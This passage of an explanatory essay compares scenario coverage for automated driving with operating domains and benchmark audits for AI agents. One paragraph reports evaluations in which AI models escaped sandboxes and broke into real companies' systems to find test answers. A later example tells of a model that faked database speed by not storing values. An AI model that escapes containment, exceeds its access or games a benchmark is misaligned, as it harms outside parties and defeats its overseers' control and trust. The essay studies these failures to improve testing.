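where the sum runs over all combinations of a tag and a category. The minimum stops common situations from making up for rare ones. If *n* is 10, a combination with 4 examples contributes 4, while one with 50,000 contributes only 10.

They tried this on HighD, a collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the automated car, and software extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Combining the categories with 18 tags gave 180 combinations. Coverage was 100% when ten examples of each combination were required. When a hundred are required, the published counts give 96.6%, because nine combinations fall short. The rarest combination, with 12 examples, is a lane change by the automated car while a vehicle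 near it moves to the right.

The 100% score applies only to those 18 tags, which describe the type, position, speed and movement of nearby vehicles. None of the tags covers weather, light or pedestrians, so a database with no rain would get the same score.

De Gelder and colleagues also measured how much of the recorded driving fitted at least one of the ten categories on the list. About 75% of the moments did. In the remaining 25%, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything the categories describe. This measure can reveal a kind of situation that nobody thought to list. A retailer could do the same by sorting real support conversations into its list of request types and looking at those that fit none.

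A high coverage figure is also easy to reach without a useful list of scenarios. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the 75% to 100%. So would replacing the list with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", which would cover every moment but barely distinguish between situations. Errors in the software that recognises scenarios can also raise or lower the figure. De Gelder and colleagues don't propose how high it should be. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of methods for finding dangerous situations, describes a similar dependence on the initial list. Where researchers grouped scenarios by their features, coverage was only as complete as the features they had chosen.

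### The price of proving safety by driving

Manufacturers need lists of scenarios because showing that a car is safe by test driving alone would take too long. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. This is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

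That figure assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of the same size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Having an 80% chance of showing that automated cars are 20% safer than human drivers, if they are, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

Road testing is feasible for more common events. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without one, which would take the hundred cars a month. Kalra and Paddock conclude that road tests can't establish the fatality rate before the cars go on sale. They recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, but expect uncertainty to remain even then.

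Their calculation uses only the car's mileage as evidence of its safety. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes a later version that estimates how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had from their other precautions. The contributor considers this more realistic but says that strong claims remain hard to prove because the result depends heavily on that prior confidence, much as Littlewood and Strigini found for aircraft software.

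Scenario testing requires fewer miles because it leaves out the uneventful ones. If a dangerously close cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles, a fleet would encounter about 2,750 of them in 275 million miles, and a simulator could run 2,750 without the driving in between. Weighting the failure rate for each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs in recorded traffic would then give an overall failure rate, as it did for the refund agent.

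At its best, scenario coverage takes both the list of scenarios and their frequencies from recorded traffic, so neither depends entirely on the designers' imagination. Outsiders can read the list and object to what is missing. After a failure on the road, engineers can add it to the suite and run many variations of it against every later version of the software. Road mileage alone offers none of these benefits, and neither do most agent benchmarks. However, the overall rate is only as reliable as the simulator that produced the rate for each scenario.

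### Evidence that the simulator can be trusted

A simulated car may avoid every collision because its brakes grip better than real ones, so regulators do not rely on simulation alone. In 2021 the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) set out a "multi-pillar" method for approving automated vehicles, which combines evidence from several kinds of test. The method requires the scenarios to cover the car's operational design domain adequately, as de Gelder and colleagues explain.

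The UNECE forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The proposal combined simulation, track tests and road tests with a requirement to monitor cars after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The manufacturer also has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

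Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a "testing credibility framework" that was already in an earlier draft of the regulation. Manufacturers must show that their validation methods, including simulation, track tests and road tests, are credible. To check a simulator, a manufacturer might brake a real car from 110 km/h on a wet track, repeat the manoeuvre in simulation and compare the stopping distances. If the distances matched, that would be evidence that the simulator models braking on wet roads accurately, but it would be weak evidence about ice and no evidence about whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

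The rules thus require manufacturers to prove fidelity and coverage separately, but they leave much to judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to argue that its scenarios were adequate, because no coverage percentage counts as a pass mark. It must then report what happens on the road, which may show that the argument was wrong.

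### Surprises that no list contains

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that lists of scenarios can ever be long enough. He says simulation "only tests things you have thought of". *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and complete a billion miles of testing.

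The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. Testing reveals every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. Testing reveals about 1% of them, and after the engineers fix those, the car meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. Koopman suspects that real roads are more like the second case, which statisticians call a heavy tail. A list built from recorded traffic would not help in that case, because most of the dangerous kinds would be missing from the recordings.

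A manufacturer could measure the heavy tail and find out which case it is in, at least if it records its surprises and sorts them consistently. Each car would meet about 1,000 surprises in its billion miles. Hardly any kind would turn up only once for the first car, while about 990 of the second car's 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind. Using the method that Böhme borrowed from ecology, the manufacturer would estimate the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind at almost zero for the first car and about 99% for the second.

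The sorting is difficult because ordinary things can combine into a new situation. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian who rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a road worker who holds a stop sign on a pole. In the first case the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. In the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a suite that covered every triple of objects could count both as covered after testing only one. The cases differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and a tester has to know that this matters before adding it as a condition.

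Koopman asks whether manufacturers can catch enough such cases, without catching all of them, for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible. In the meantime, robotaxi companies depend on remote staff who step in when a car signals for help, which works only if the car's software detects that it needs help.

His definition of "edge case" makes the objection harder to test. He counts anything under-represented in a car's training data, however common it is on the road, and holds that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment fault has by definition met an edge case. Every such mistake then counts as an edge case, so accidents can't show whether rare and unlisted events are the main problem. It is more useful to ask whether a reasonable list would have included the situations in which cars failed.

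### School buses and a flooded road

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the cause. The software had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including school buses. A release of 20 August changed how it predicted the intentions of other road users, and after that it sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and needing to move.

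The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A stopped school bus is a common scenario and easy to think of. The feature had been present before August without causing this behaviour, and the failure occurred only after a change elsewhere in the software. Scenario results and miles driven before the release, including miles counted in a Kalra and Paddock calculation, would have been evidence about an earlier version of the software. A suite could have caught the fault only if engineers had rerun its school-bus scenarios on the new version, for long enough that the car could stop and then drive on.

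Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed. These incidents show that the problem persisted, but not that it became more frequent, because the period after the correction was much longer than the period before it. They fit Koopman's warning that retraining a car on a known case may fail.

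Another recall followed an accident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but didn't stop. The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. In combinatorial terms, this is a failure with two conditions, deep water and a fast road. A test suite that covered all pairs of weather and road type would include it if someone had listed floods among the weather conditions.

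Waymo first tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on the software, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). In effect, it shrank the operating domain to exclude the part that was untested or badly handled, without making the cars any better at handling floods. A written domain makes this possible, and shrinking it is quicker than repairing the software, but the car still has to stay out of places where the weather has changed.

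Another recall, in a report dated July 2026, concerned freeway construction zones. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two later ones, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. Any careful list of scenarios for city and freeway driving would include roadworks, closed lanes and people directing traffic, so these cases suggest that a list can include a category but miss the version of it that causes trouble. However, they are a poor sample for judging Koopman's claim, because a company can recall its cars only for a defect that someone has described, and a surprise that happens once may never lead to a recall.

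## Specifying where an AI agent is meant to operate

After the accident in San Antonio, Waymo could keep its cars off flooded roads by narrowing the operating domain it had already written. A company with an AI agent would first have to decide what belongs in such a document.

Researchers have proposed at least three formats for specifying where a system is meant to operate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts the operating domain from cars to AI systems in general, to help identify hazards. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks and their supervisors describe every agent in the same terms. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines a formal "operational envelope" from which a program can generate tests.

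| Proposal | Fields to fill in |
|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Application, such as health or finance; people involved, including users, supervisors and the people whose data the system uses; vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or the interface; protected characteristics, such as age and race; assets, such as data and money |
| Hsu and colleagues | Use case; data; operational scope; customer population; jurisdiction; cost of failure. Alongside these: level of autonomy, permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and controls |
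| Luong Tuan and Sanyal | Permitted actions; subject areas; properties that must always hold; regulations; level of autonomy |

### How the three formats work

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular design under particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Assessors therefore choose one application, go through the combinations of the other fields and ask what could go wrong in each. One sample entry covers a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. Its fields are health, end user, training data, race and data, and the possible effect is a missed cancer in someone who isn't white. Khlaaf gives three such entries but reports no trial of the method, and leaves others to estimate how likely each hazard is.

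Hsu and colleagues give a preliminary list of 52 candidate uses in finance, from complaint handling to margin calls. Each use has many variants, depending on the customers it serves, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction. In one worked example, an agent reviews alerts about possible money laundering at a retail bank. The agent's domain includes two patterns of suspicious transfers and excludes sanctions evasion and terrorist financing. The claim that the agent is reliable holds for a month, or until someone changes the model, the tools or the controls.

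Their format also requires an agent that recognises a request from outside its domain to halt, refuse or pass the request to a person. A market research agent, for example, should refuse to act on a margin call. If the agent carries on, the claim about its domain is false. Testers can therefore check how an agent handles requests outside its domain, which most benchmarks of task success don't cover.

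Luong Tuan and Sanyal's envelope is the most precise of the three. In their example, a compliance agent may flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of report and escalate a case, but it must not approve a loan or tell a customer that it has filed a report about them. A run stays inside the envelope only if, at every step, the action is on the permitted list, the subject is in scope, and all the properties and regulations hold. Most of this describes how the agent should behave. The format has no field for operating conditions such as the language customers write in or a database that stops responding, which are closer to what weather is for a car.

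### What the trials found

Hsu and colleagues had not yet compiled a profile for a real deployment when they circulated their draft in September 2026. Luong Tuan and Sanyal ran a pilot that compared four ways of getting a language model to write test scenarios, across five combinations of industry and country, and checked the results against 125 legal requirements. One method used their structured description of an industry's rules, and another crossed invented personas with scenario categories.

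The structured method covered 48.3% of the requirements, and the personas covered 33.1%. A plain prompt with only the agent's role and industry covered 41%, and a prompt with unstructured extracts from the same description covered 45%. The structured method's lead over these two prompts was too small to rule out chance. The structured method may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers withheld 30% of the rules from its prompt to avoid circularity.

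Scenarios that covered more of the rules did not detect more faults. When the researchers ran the scenarios on agents with 25 planted faults, the structured method's scenarios exposed 40% of them, while the other methods' exposed 48% to 57%. That shortfall didn't appear consistently when other models wrote the scenarios, so it may be weak evidence about the method. But the pilot gives no reason to think that a suite covering more of the written rules will catch more mistakes. No agent reached the 95% pass rate that the framework requires for approval. Luong Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform, and one author designed both the structured description and the checklist used as the answer key.

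*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave a related proposal a larger trial, testing 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Its "deployment profile" combines an agent with a rule for which of its answers a clinician must review. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. A document that left out the reviewers would make these systems look interchangeable. The calculation assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of those in use, so it depends on a correct description of the operating domain but does not test whether the description is correct.

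### A domain for the refund agent

The retailer's policies and software settings would supply some of the fields, but staff know things that aren't in any policy. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) recommends interviews to find informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure. Its "Context Brief" also separates questions that testers can answer by examining a model's outputs from those that require observing it in use. The paper illustrates the brief with a rail company's hiring software but doesn't report a trial.

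A short operating domain for the refund agent might look like this. For anything in the third column, the agent must stop and transfer the conversation to staff.

| Field | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Can testers list the values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers who have an order number and write for themselves | Gift recipients, relatives, software acting for a customer | Kinds of user, yes; what they do, no |
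| Tools | Identity check, order lookup, policy lookup, refund, transfer to staff | Any other tool, and any code the agent writes | Yes |
| Permissions | One refund per order, up to 100 dollars, to the original method of payment | Larger refunds, vouchers, changes to an order | Yes |
| Data | Orders from the past year and the current refund policy | Other customers' orders, full card numbers | Database fields, yes; notes typed by staff, no |
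| Languages | English, including spelling mistakes and names with accents | All other languages | Languages, yes; wordings, no |
| Faults | One tool is slow, returns an error or finds no record | Several tools fail together | Only faults that someone has thought of |
| Hostile input | False damage claims, requests about another person's order, instructions hidden in a message | Nothing, because attackers choose what to send | Only known kinds of attack |

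The accented names come from a case that Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe. An agent on trial at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A field containing only "Vietnamese" would not have prompted anyone to test for this.

Excluding gift recipients from an agent's written scope has no effect unless the agent recognises them. In the earlier example, they made up 5% of requests and raised the deployed failure rate to 4.63%. If the agent now transfers 90% of them to staff, which counts as a correct outcome, and still mishandles 60% of the remaining gift recipients, the failure rate falls to 1.93%. If it recognises and transfers only half of them, the rate is 3.13%.

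Testers therefore need to measure how often the agent fails to stop when it should. By the 3/n rule, they need about 30 gift-recipient conversations without a miss to show that the agent overlooks no more than one in ten. They also have to count the ordinary customers it transfers by mistake, since an agent that transferred everyone would pass this test.

### Where the comparison with roads breaks down

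The tools and permissions are easier to list than road conditions, because the retailer chooses them and software can enforce the list. Free text is much harder to specify. Engineers can describe a cut-in by two speeds and a gap, but two messages can match in every field above even though one is a neat sentence and the other is a forwarded email about three different orders. Testers could add fields for length and number of orders, but they would still be guessing which features of the wording affect the model's behavior.

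Customers also change their behavior in response to the agent. People who learn that it never asks for a photograph may report more damage. The weather doesn't respond to a robotaxi in this way, although other drivers can learn to cut in front of a cautious one. A written exclusion is useless against deliberate attackers, because the retailer can't stop someone from sending a hostile message, whereas a robotaxi company can keep its cars off the road when it snows.

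If an agent can write and run code, even a list of its tools is incomplete, because each program it writes is in effect a new tool. Hsu and colleagues face a similar problem with platforms on which bank staff build their own agents, choosing tools as they go. They propose replacing the list of activities with a claim about the agents' limits, which one counterexample would disprove. Software would cap how much the agents can do without approval, block certain kinds of action and keep each session's data separate.

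Such limits need testing too. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in its sandbox and reached the internet. To find the test's answers, it then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models got out through a misconfigured environment and entered real companies' systems. The models' instructions had said there was no internet access, and the models treated the systems as part of the exercise. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out that the models had no instruction to stop when their surroundings contradicted the description. An operating domain can include that instruction, but testers would have to contradict the description on purpose to see whether the agent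 follows it.

### No stronger than the weakest part

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the domain is part of a claim, not a qualification to add afterwards. They use the example of California's reports on how often automated test cars disengage. Companies choose different routes and conditions, so a lower rate may reflect easier driving. Different conditions may likewise explain why the two retailers had widely different failure rates with an identical agent.

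In Singh and colleagues' scheme, a sandbox result supports a claim about deployment only after it passes the six filters of the assumption gate. Fidelity and coverage have the meanings used so far. Observability concerns what the testers could measure, and containment concerns which harms the safeguards would prevent. Transfer is the reason to expect the same result outside the sandbox, and governance covers who can audit the evidence and who approved it.

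They grade evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim gets the lowest grade among all the parts it depends on:

strength of the claim = min (grades of the parts whose failure would defeat it)

A part counts as absent if there is too little public evidence to grade it. Singh and colleagues grade fifteen dimensions in full, but the six filters are enough to illustrate the rule for the refund agent. Suppose we claim that fewer than 1% of conversations inside the written domain will end in a wrong refund. The evidence and grades in this example are invented.

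| Filter | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 750 passed tests of each of the four kinds of request, but only 20 with a failing tool | Moderate |
| Fidelity | Simulated customers write neatly, and nobody has compared them with real ones | Weak |
| Observability | The harness records every tool call and database change | Strong |
| Containment | Software blocks refunds above 100 dollars, and testers have tried to get past it | Strong |
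| Transfer | A trial on 40 real conversations from a single week | Weak |
| Governance | A named manager approved the domain, without recording why it excludes certain cases | Moderate |

The claim is weak, and it would stay weak even if the testers doubled the number of sandbox tests or ran a larger trial on real conversations, unless they also improved the simulated customers. If the suite contained no attacks, there would be no evidence for a claim that the agent resists fraud, however well the agent handled honest customers.

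Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two existing sandboxes, one with copied websites and one with mock tools. They rate high scores in these sandboxes as strong evidence about performance on the tasks tested, but as no evidence that an agent can safely use someone's real accounts, because the sandboxes leave out the consequences of real transactions.

The result depends on which parts someone decides are essential. For cars and industrial equipment, Singh and colleagues take the essential parts from safety standards. They have no such standard for agents that use tools, so they rely on a list of threats instead and accept that the result is easier to dispute.

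The rule can also be too harsh. Disputed deliveries, for example, are so rare at the first retailer that a weak grade for imitating them shouldn't invalidate a claim about its overall failure rate. When testers know how common each kind of request is, a numerical limit is more informative than the lowest grade. The rule is better suited to parts that nobody can quantify, where readers might otherwise assume the best. Specialists in the credibility of simulations considered combining grades this way and preferred to keep them separate. Hsu and colleagues use the same minimum for their headline level of assurance but also show the level for each part, which avoids most of the problem.

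### What regulators require

US banks have no specific rule for this. According to Hsu and colleagues, the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk and referred banks to their general risk practices. Hsu used to head one of those agencies. In the same draft, Hsu and colleagues also compare several broader frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act, and conclude that none measures the reliability of a particular deployed agent.

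Vietnam's AI law classifies AI systems in banking and insurance as high-risk and requires them to comply by September 2027. Luong Tuan and Sanyal offer their framework as a way to comply, and complain that official frameworks specify what to verify but not how.

The EU's AI Act also provides for "regulatory sandboxes", where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Singh and colleagues warn against treating participation as technical proof. Participation can show that a company followed a supervised process, but the simulated customers in its tests may still be unrealistic.

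### The part of the world that nobody wrote down

Krentsel and colleagues doubt that any description of an environment can be complete. They distinguish the requirement gap, between what people want and what they have written down, from the model gap, between the real world and the description of it that testers use. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements in the described environment leaves both gaps open.

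In one of their examples, an AI system had to speed up a database that stores values and returns them on request. It made the database about six times faster by not storing the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them when asked. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written that a database must keep arbitrary data, and a model gap, because real data isn't predictable. Closing one gap would not have closed the other. The refund agent has requirement gaps too. A manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until the agent has paid one out.

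They argue that nobody can certify the model gap as closed, because adding a missing condition to the description only produces a longer description that may also leave something out. Testing directly in the real world avoids the need for a description, but many conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to try, and the world changes after the test.

They make an exception for small, fixed worlds. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a tester can check them all, although this doesn't show how the circuit behaves when it overheats. Parts of the refund agent can be checked just as conclusively. Programmers can determine whether the harness can ever send a refund above 100 dollars, because that depends on a short piece of code, but they can't determine in the same way whether a false story about a cracked kettle will deceive the agent. The retailer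 can reduce this second problem by moving decisions from the model into code wherever the rule is clear enough.

For the rest, Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring the assumptions as well as the results. The retailer could track the share of messages in other languages, the payment service's response time and the number of conversations that fit none of the listed kinds. It would need to choose a response to each alert in advance, such as sending all affected requests to staff. Monitoring the assumptions can reveal a departure from the domain before the agent makes a visible mistake. But monitors based on the same document can have the same omissions, so Krentsel and colleagues also want independent measurements.

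The problem gets worse when the other party is an agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. In the third setting, some counterparties are unknown, and failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover.

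An operating domain can describe a second agent if the retailer knows which one it is. Hsu and colleagues would include the messages between the two agents and anything the second may do on the refund agent's behalf. But a customer's shopping assistant may come from any company, change suddenly and write like a person. The refund agent's domain excludes these assistants, yet the agent may have no way to tell when it is talking to one. Testers can try a range of shopping assistants, but only those that already exist.

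A written description of the agent's domain, even if incomplete, is more useful than a bare score. A reader who sees only "16.5% failures" can't tell whether the suite included gift recipients, foreign languages or a payment service that stops responding. With the description and a record of tests against it, the reader can see that only 20 tests had a failing tool and that gift recipients were out of scope. In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the statement of what is out of scope is longer than the claim. The description doesn't reveal what its writers never thought of, but it lets a customer service worker or a regulator point to what is missing.

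It also tempts people to exclude whatever the agent does badly. Removing gift-card orders and disputed deliveries from the domain would cut the failure rate inside it from 23.1% to 1.3% for the first retailer and 3.7% for the second. The domain would still contain 98% of the first retailer's requests but only 30% of the second's, whose staff would have to handle the other 70%.

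## Audits of what agent benchmarks contain

Few published benchmarks state their operating domain, so anyone who wants to know what a score covers has to read the tasks. Several teams have done this, some for one benchmark and others for dozens. They compare the tasks with lists of real work and check whether the graders reward the right results.

### Where the tasks come from

Benchmark designers collect real requests (the first two benchmarks in this table), ask experts to write tasks (the third), or build tasks around an application (the last three).

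| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | What the agent does | How the grader decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Problems that people reported to 12 open-source Python projects and developers then fixed | Changes the code | Runs tests on the changed program |
| Remote Labor Index | Real remote-work projects | Delivers the finished project | Experts judge whether a client would find it at least as good as a human's version |
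| GDPval | Requests written by people who work in the occupations tested | Produces a document or other piece of professional work | Trained reviewers assess it |
| WebArena | Tasks for copied websites | Answers a question or changes something on the site | Matches text, checks the site or asks a language model |
| OSWorld | Tasks for desktop programs | Changes files or settings | Checks the final state of the computer |
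| τ-bench | Customer service tasks for an airline and a shop | Serves a simulated customer under written rules | Checks the database and sometimes looks for words in the reply |

In *Work Agents*, a survey of 79 benchmarks, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find that methods of creating benchmark tasks trade control for realism. Experts who write tasks can set the difficulty and requirements precisely, but may leave out the conditions in which people really delegate work. Tasks taken from real requests keep more of those conditions, but which conditions they keep depends on where researchers looked and how they filtered the requests. For example, SWE-bench contains only problems that developers solved, so it leaves out complaints that nobody could make sense of. Tasks built around an application can include only results that a program can check.

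### Comparing 43 benchmarks with the labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work that Americans do. The 43 include every benchmark in the table except τ-bench.

The two lists of work came from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. One divides work into 23 job families, such as business and financial operations. Each family contains occupations, such as accountants, and each occupation contains specific tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. The other lists 41 skills, which are activities that many jobs share, such as getting information.

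A language model, GPT-5, read the benchmark tasks and named every entry on the two lists that each one involved. Wang and colleagues then calculated

coverage = different entries that at least one task involves / all entries on the list

Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work domains and 85.4% of the skills. Skills are easier to cover because a task from one narrow occupation can involve several of them.

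The definition counts complete paths through the list, from job family down to specific task. But every domain percentage in the results is a multiple of 1/23, so the figures evidently count only job families, and 56.5% is 13 of the 23. The skill total corresponds to 35 of 41. Converted in this way, the results look like this:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered, of 23 | Skills covered, of 41 |
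|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| WebArena | 812 | 9 | 18 |
| OSWorld | 418 | 7 | 19 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 2 | 5 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 13 | 35 |

GDPval alone covers 11 job families, and the other 42 benchmarks add only two. Some of the ten missing families may involve work that no software agent can do, because Wang and colleagues kept physical work on the list and found only two suitable benchmarks for it.

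### Covered after a single task

A job family counts as covered if at least one task involves it. Nine projects from the Remote Labor Index can therefore cover more families than 12,251 shopping tasks, and one task about journal entries is enough to count all of business and financial operations as covered. At its most detailed level, O\*NET lists 5,806 tasks that involve a computer. GDPval would cover less than 4% of them even if each of its tasks matched a different one.

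The coverage figure doesn't show how unevenly the benchmark tasks are distributed. Wang and colleagues found them overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3%, while architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and makes up 0.7%.

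Coverage of skills is just as uneven. Getting information and working with computers dominate the benchmarks, but weighted by their importance in each job, they account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. (The paper gives the total as under 5%, but these figures add up to 5.5%.) Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but hardly appears in the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since designers prefer tasks that are easy to state and check.

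De Gelder and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their driving database by requiring ten or a hundred examples of each combination. The 0.3% for legal work comes to about 60 examples, so legal work would count as about 60% covered under a hundred-example rule. Near-duplicates would still count under that rule. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) proposes counting a task toward coverage only if it needs a structurally different sequence of tool calls.

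Wang and colleagues also broke recorded agent runs into steps and used the number of steps as a measure of complexity. Outside computing, business and office work, most domains had few or no tasks with more than six steps. A benchmark can therefore count a job family as covered when it includes only that family's shortest tasks, much as engineers can count the driving scenario "cut-in" as covered after running only the easy versions.

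### What the labelling does to the result

Wang and colleagues labelled only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Three benchmarks supply two thirds of the total, and many of their tasks are similar. To save money, the researchers drew tasks from each large benchmark five at a time until coverage had almost stopped rising. This sampling can miss rare work. If one WebShop task in a thousand involved an extra job family, the 300 sampled tasks would miss it 74% of the time. The researchers shuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that coverage levelled off at a similar point each time, but this check doesn't cover tasks outside the sample.

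The shares also depend on how tasks were sampled. Most large benchmarks contributed 300 tasks regardless of size, so the 1.4% share for management appears to come from a mixture that weights SWE-bench and WorkArena equally, although WorkArena is seven times larger.

The labels are right about nine times in ten. The main text reports a check of 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills, while the appendix describes a check of 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93% respectively. An error rate of that size is too small to explain the concentration on computing, but it could easily double or halve a share as small as 1.4%.

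A single wrong label can make an empty family count as covered, whereas missing labels lower coverage only if GPT-5 misses every task in a family. If GPT-5 wrongly assigned one task in 10,000 to a family that no task involved, that family would have a 64% chance of counting as covered after 10,288 tasks. Ten families still stayed empty, so the errors are probably mostly between similar families. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

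Human and model labels differed most for GAIA and ColBench, whose tasks give little information about who would do the work. These benchmarks also appear to be among the broadest, with 11 and 10 job families respectively, though some of that breadth may come from the labelling.

### Which work should a benchmark match?

Wang and colleagues compare agent benchmarks with employment, and by that standard the benchmarks contain far too much programming. But programming is also prominent in how agents are currently used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its developer interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

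*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools for software work made up 67% of the total and 90% of downloads. The study did not count calls to the tools, and a downloaded tool may never run.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of companies, found much less programming. Developers reported which fields their agents served. Among 69 systems in production or on trial, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services (a system could serve several fields). These shares are rough because the respondents came largely from the researchers' own events and professional networks.

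Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Anthropic points out that counting calls gives extra weight to long jobs, such as programming with repeated edits to files. If a programming job takes ten times as many calls as any other job, and programming makes up half of all calls, then it makes up only about 9% of jobs. Pan and colleagues count a system once whether it has a hundred users or a million. Someone who wants to weight a benchmark by "actual use" therefore has to decide first whether to count calls, jobs, users or deployments.

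People also tend not to give agents work that agents do badly, so a benchmark that matched present use would contain little of the work where failures are likely. Use changes quickly too. In a separate study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. Stein found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months.

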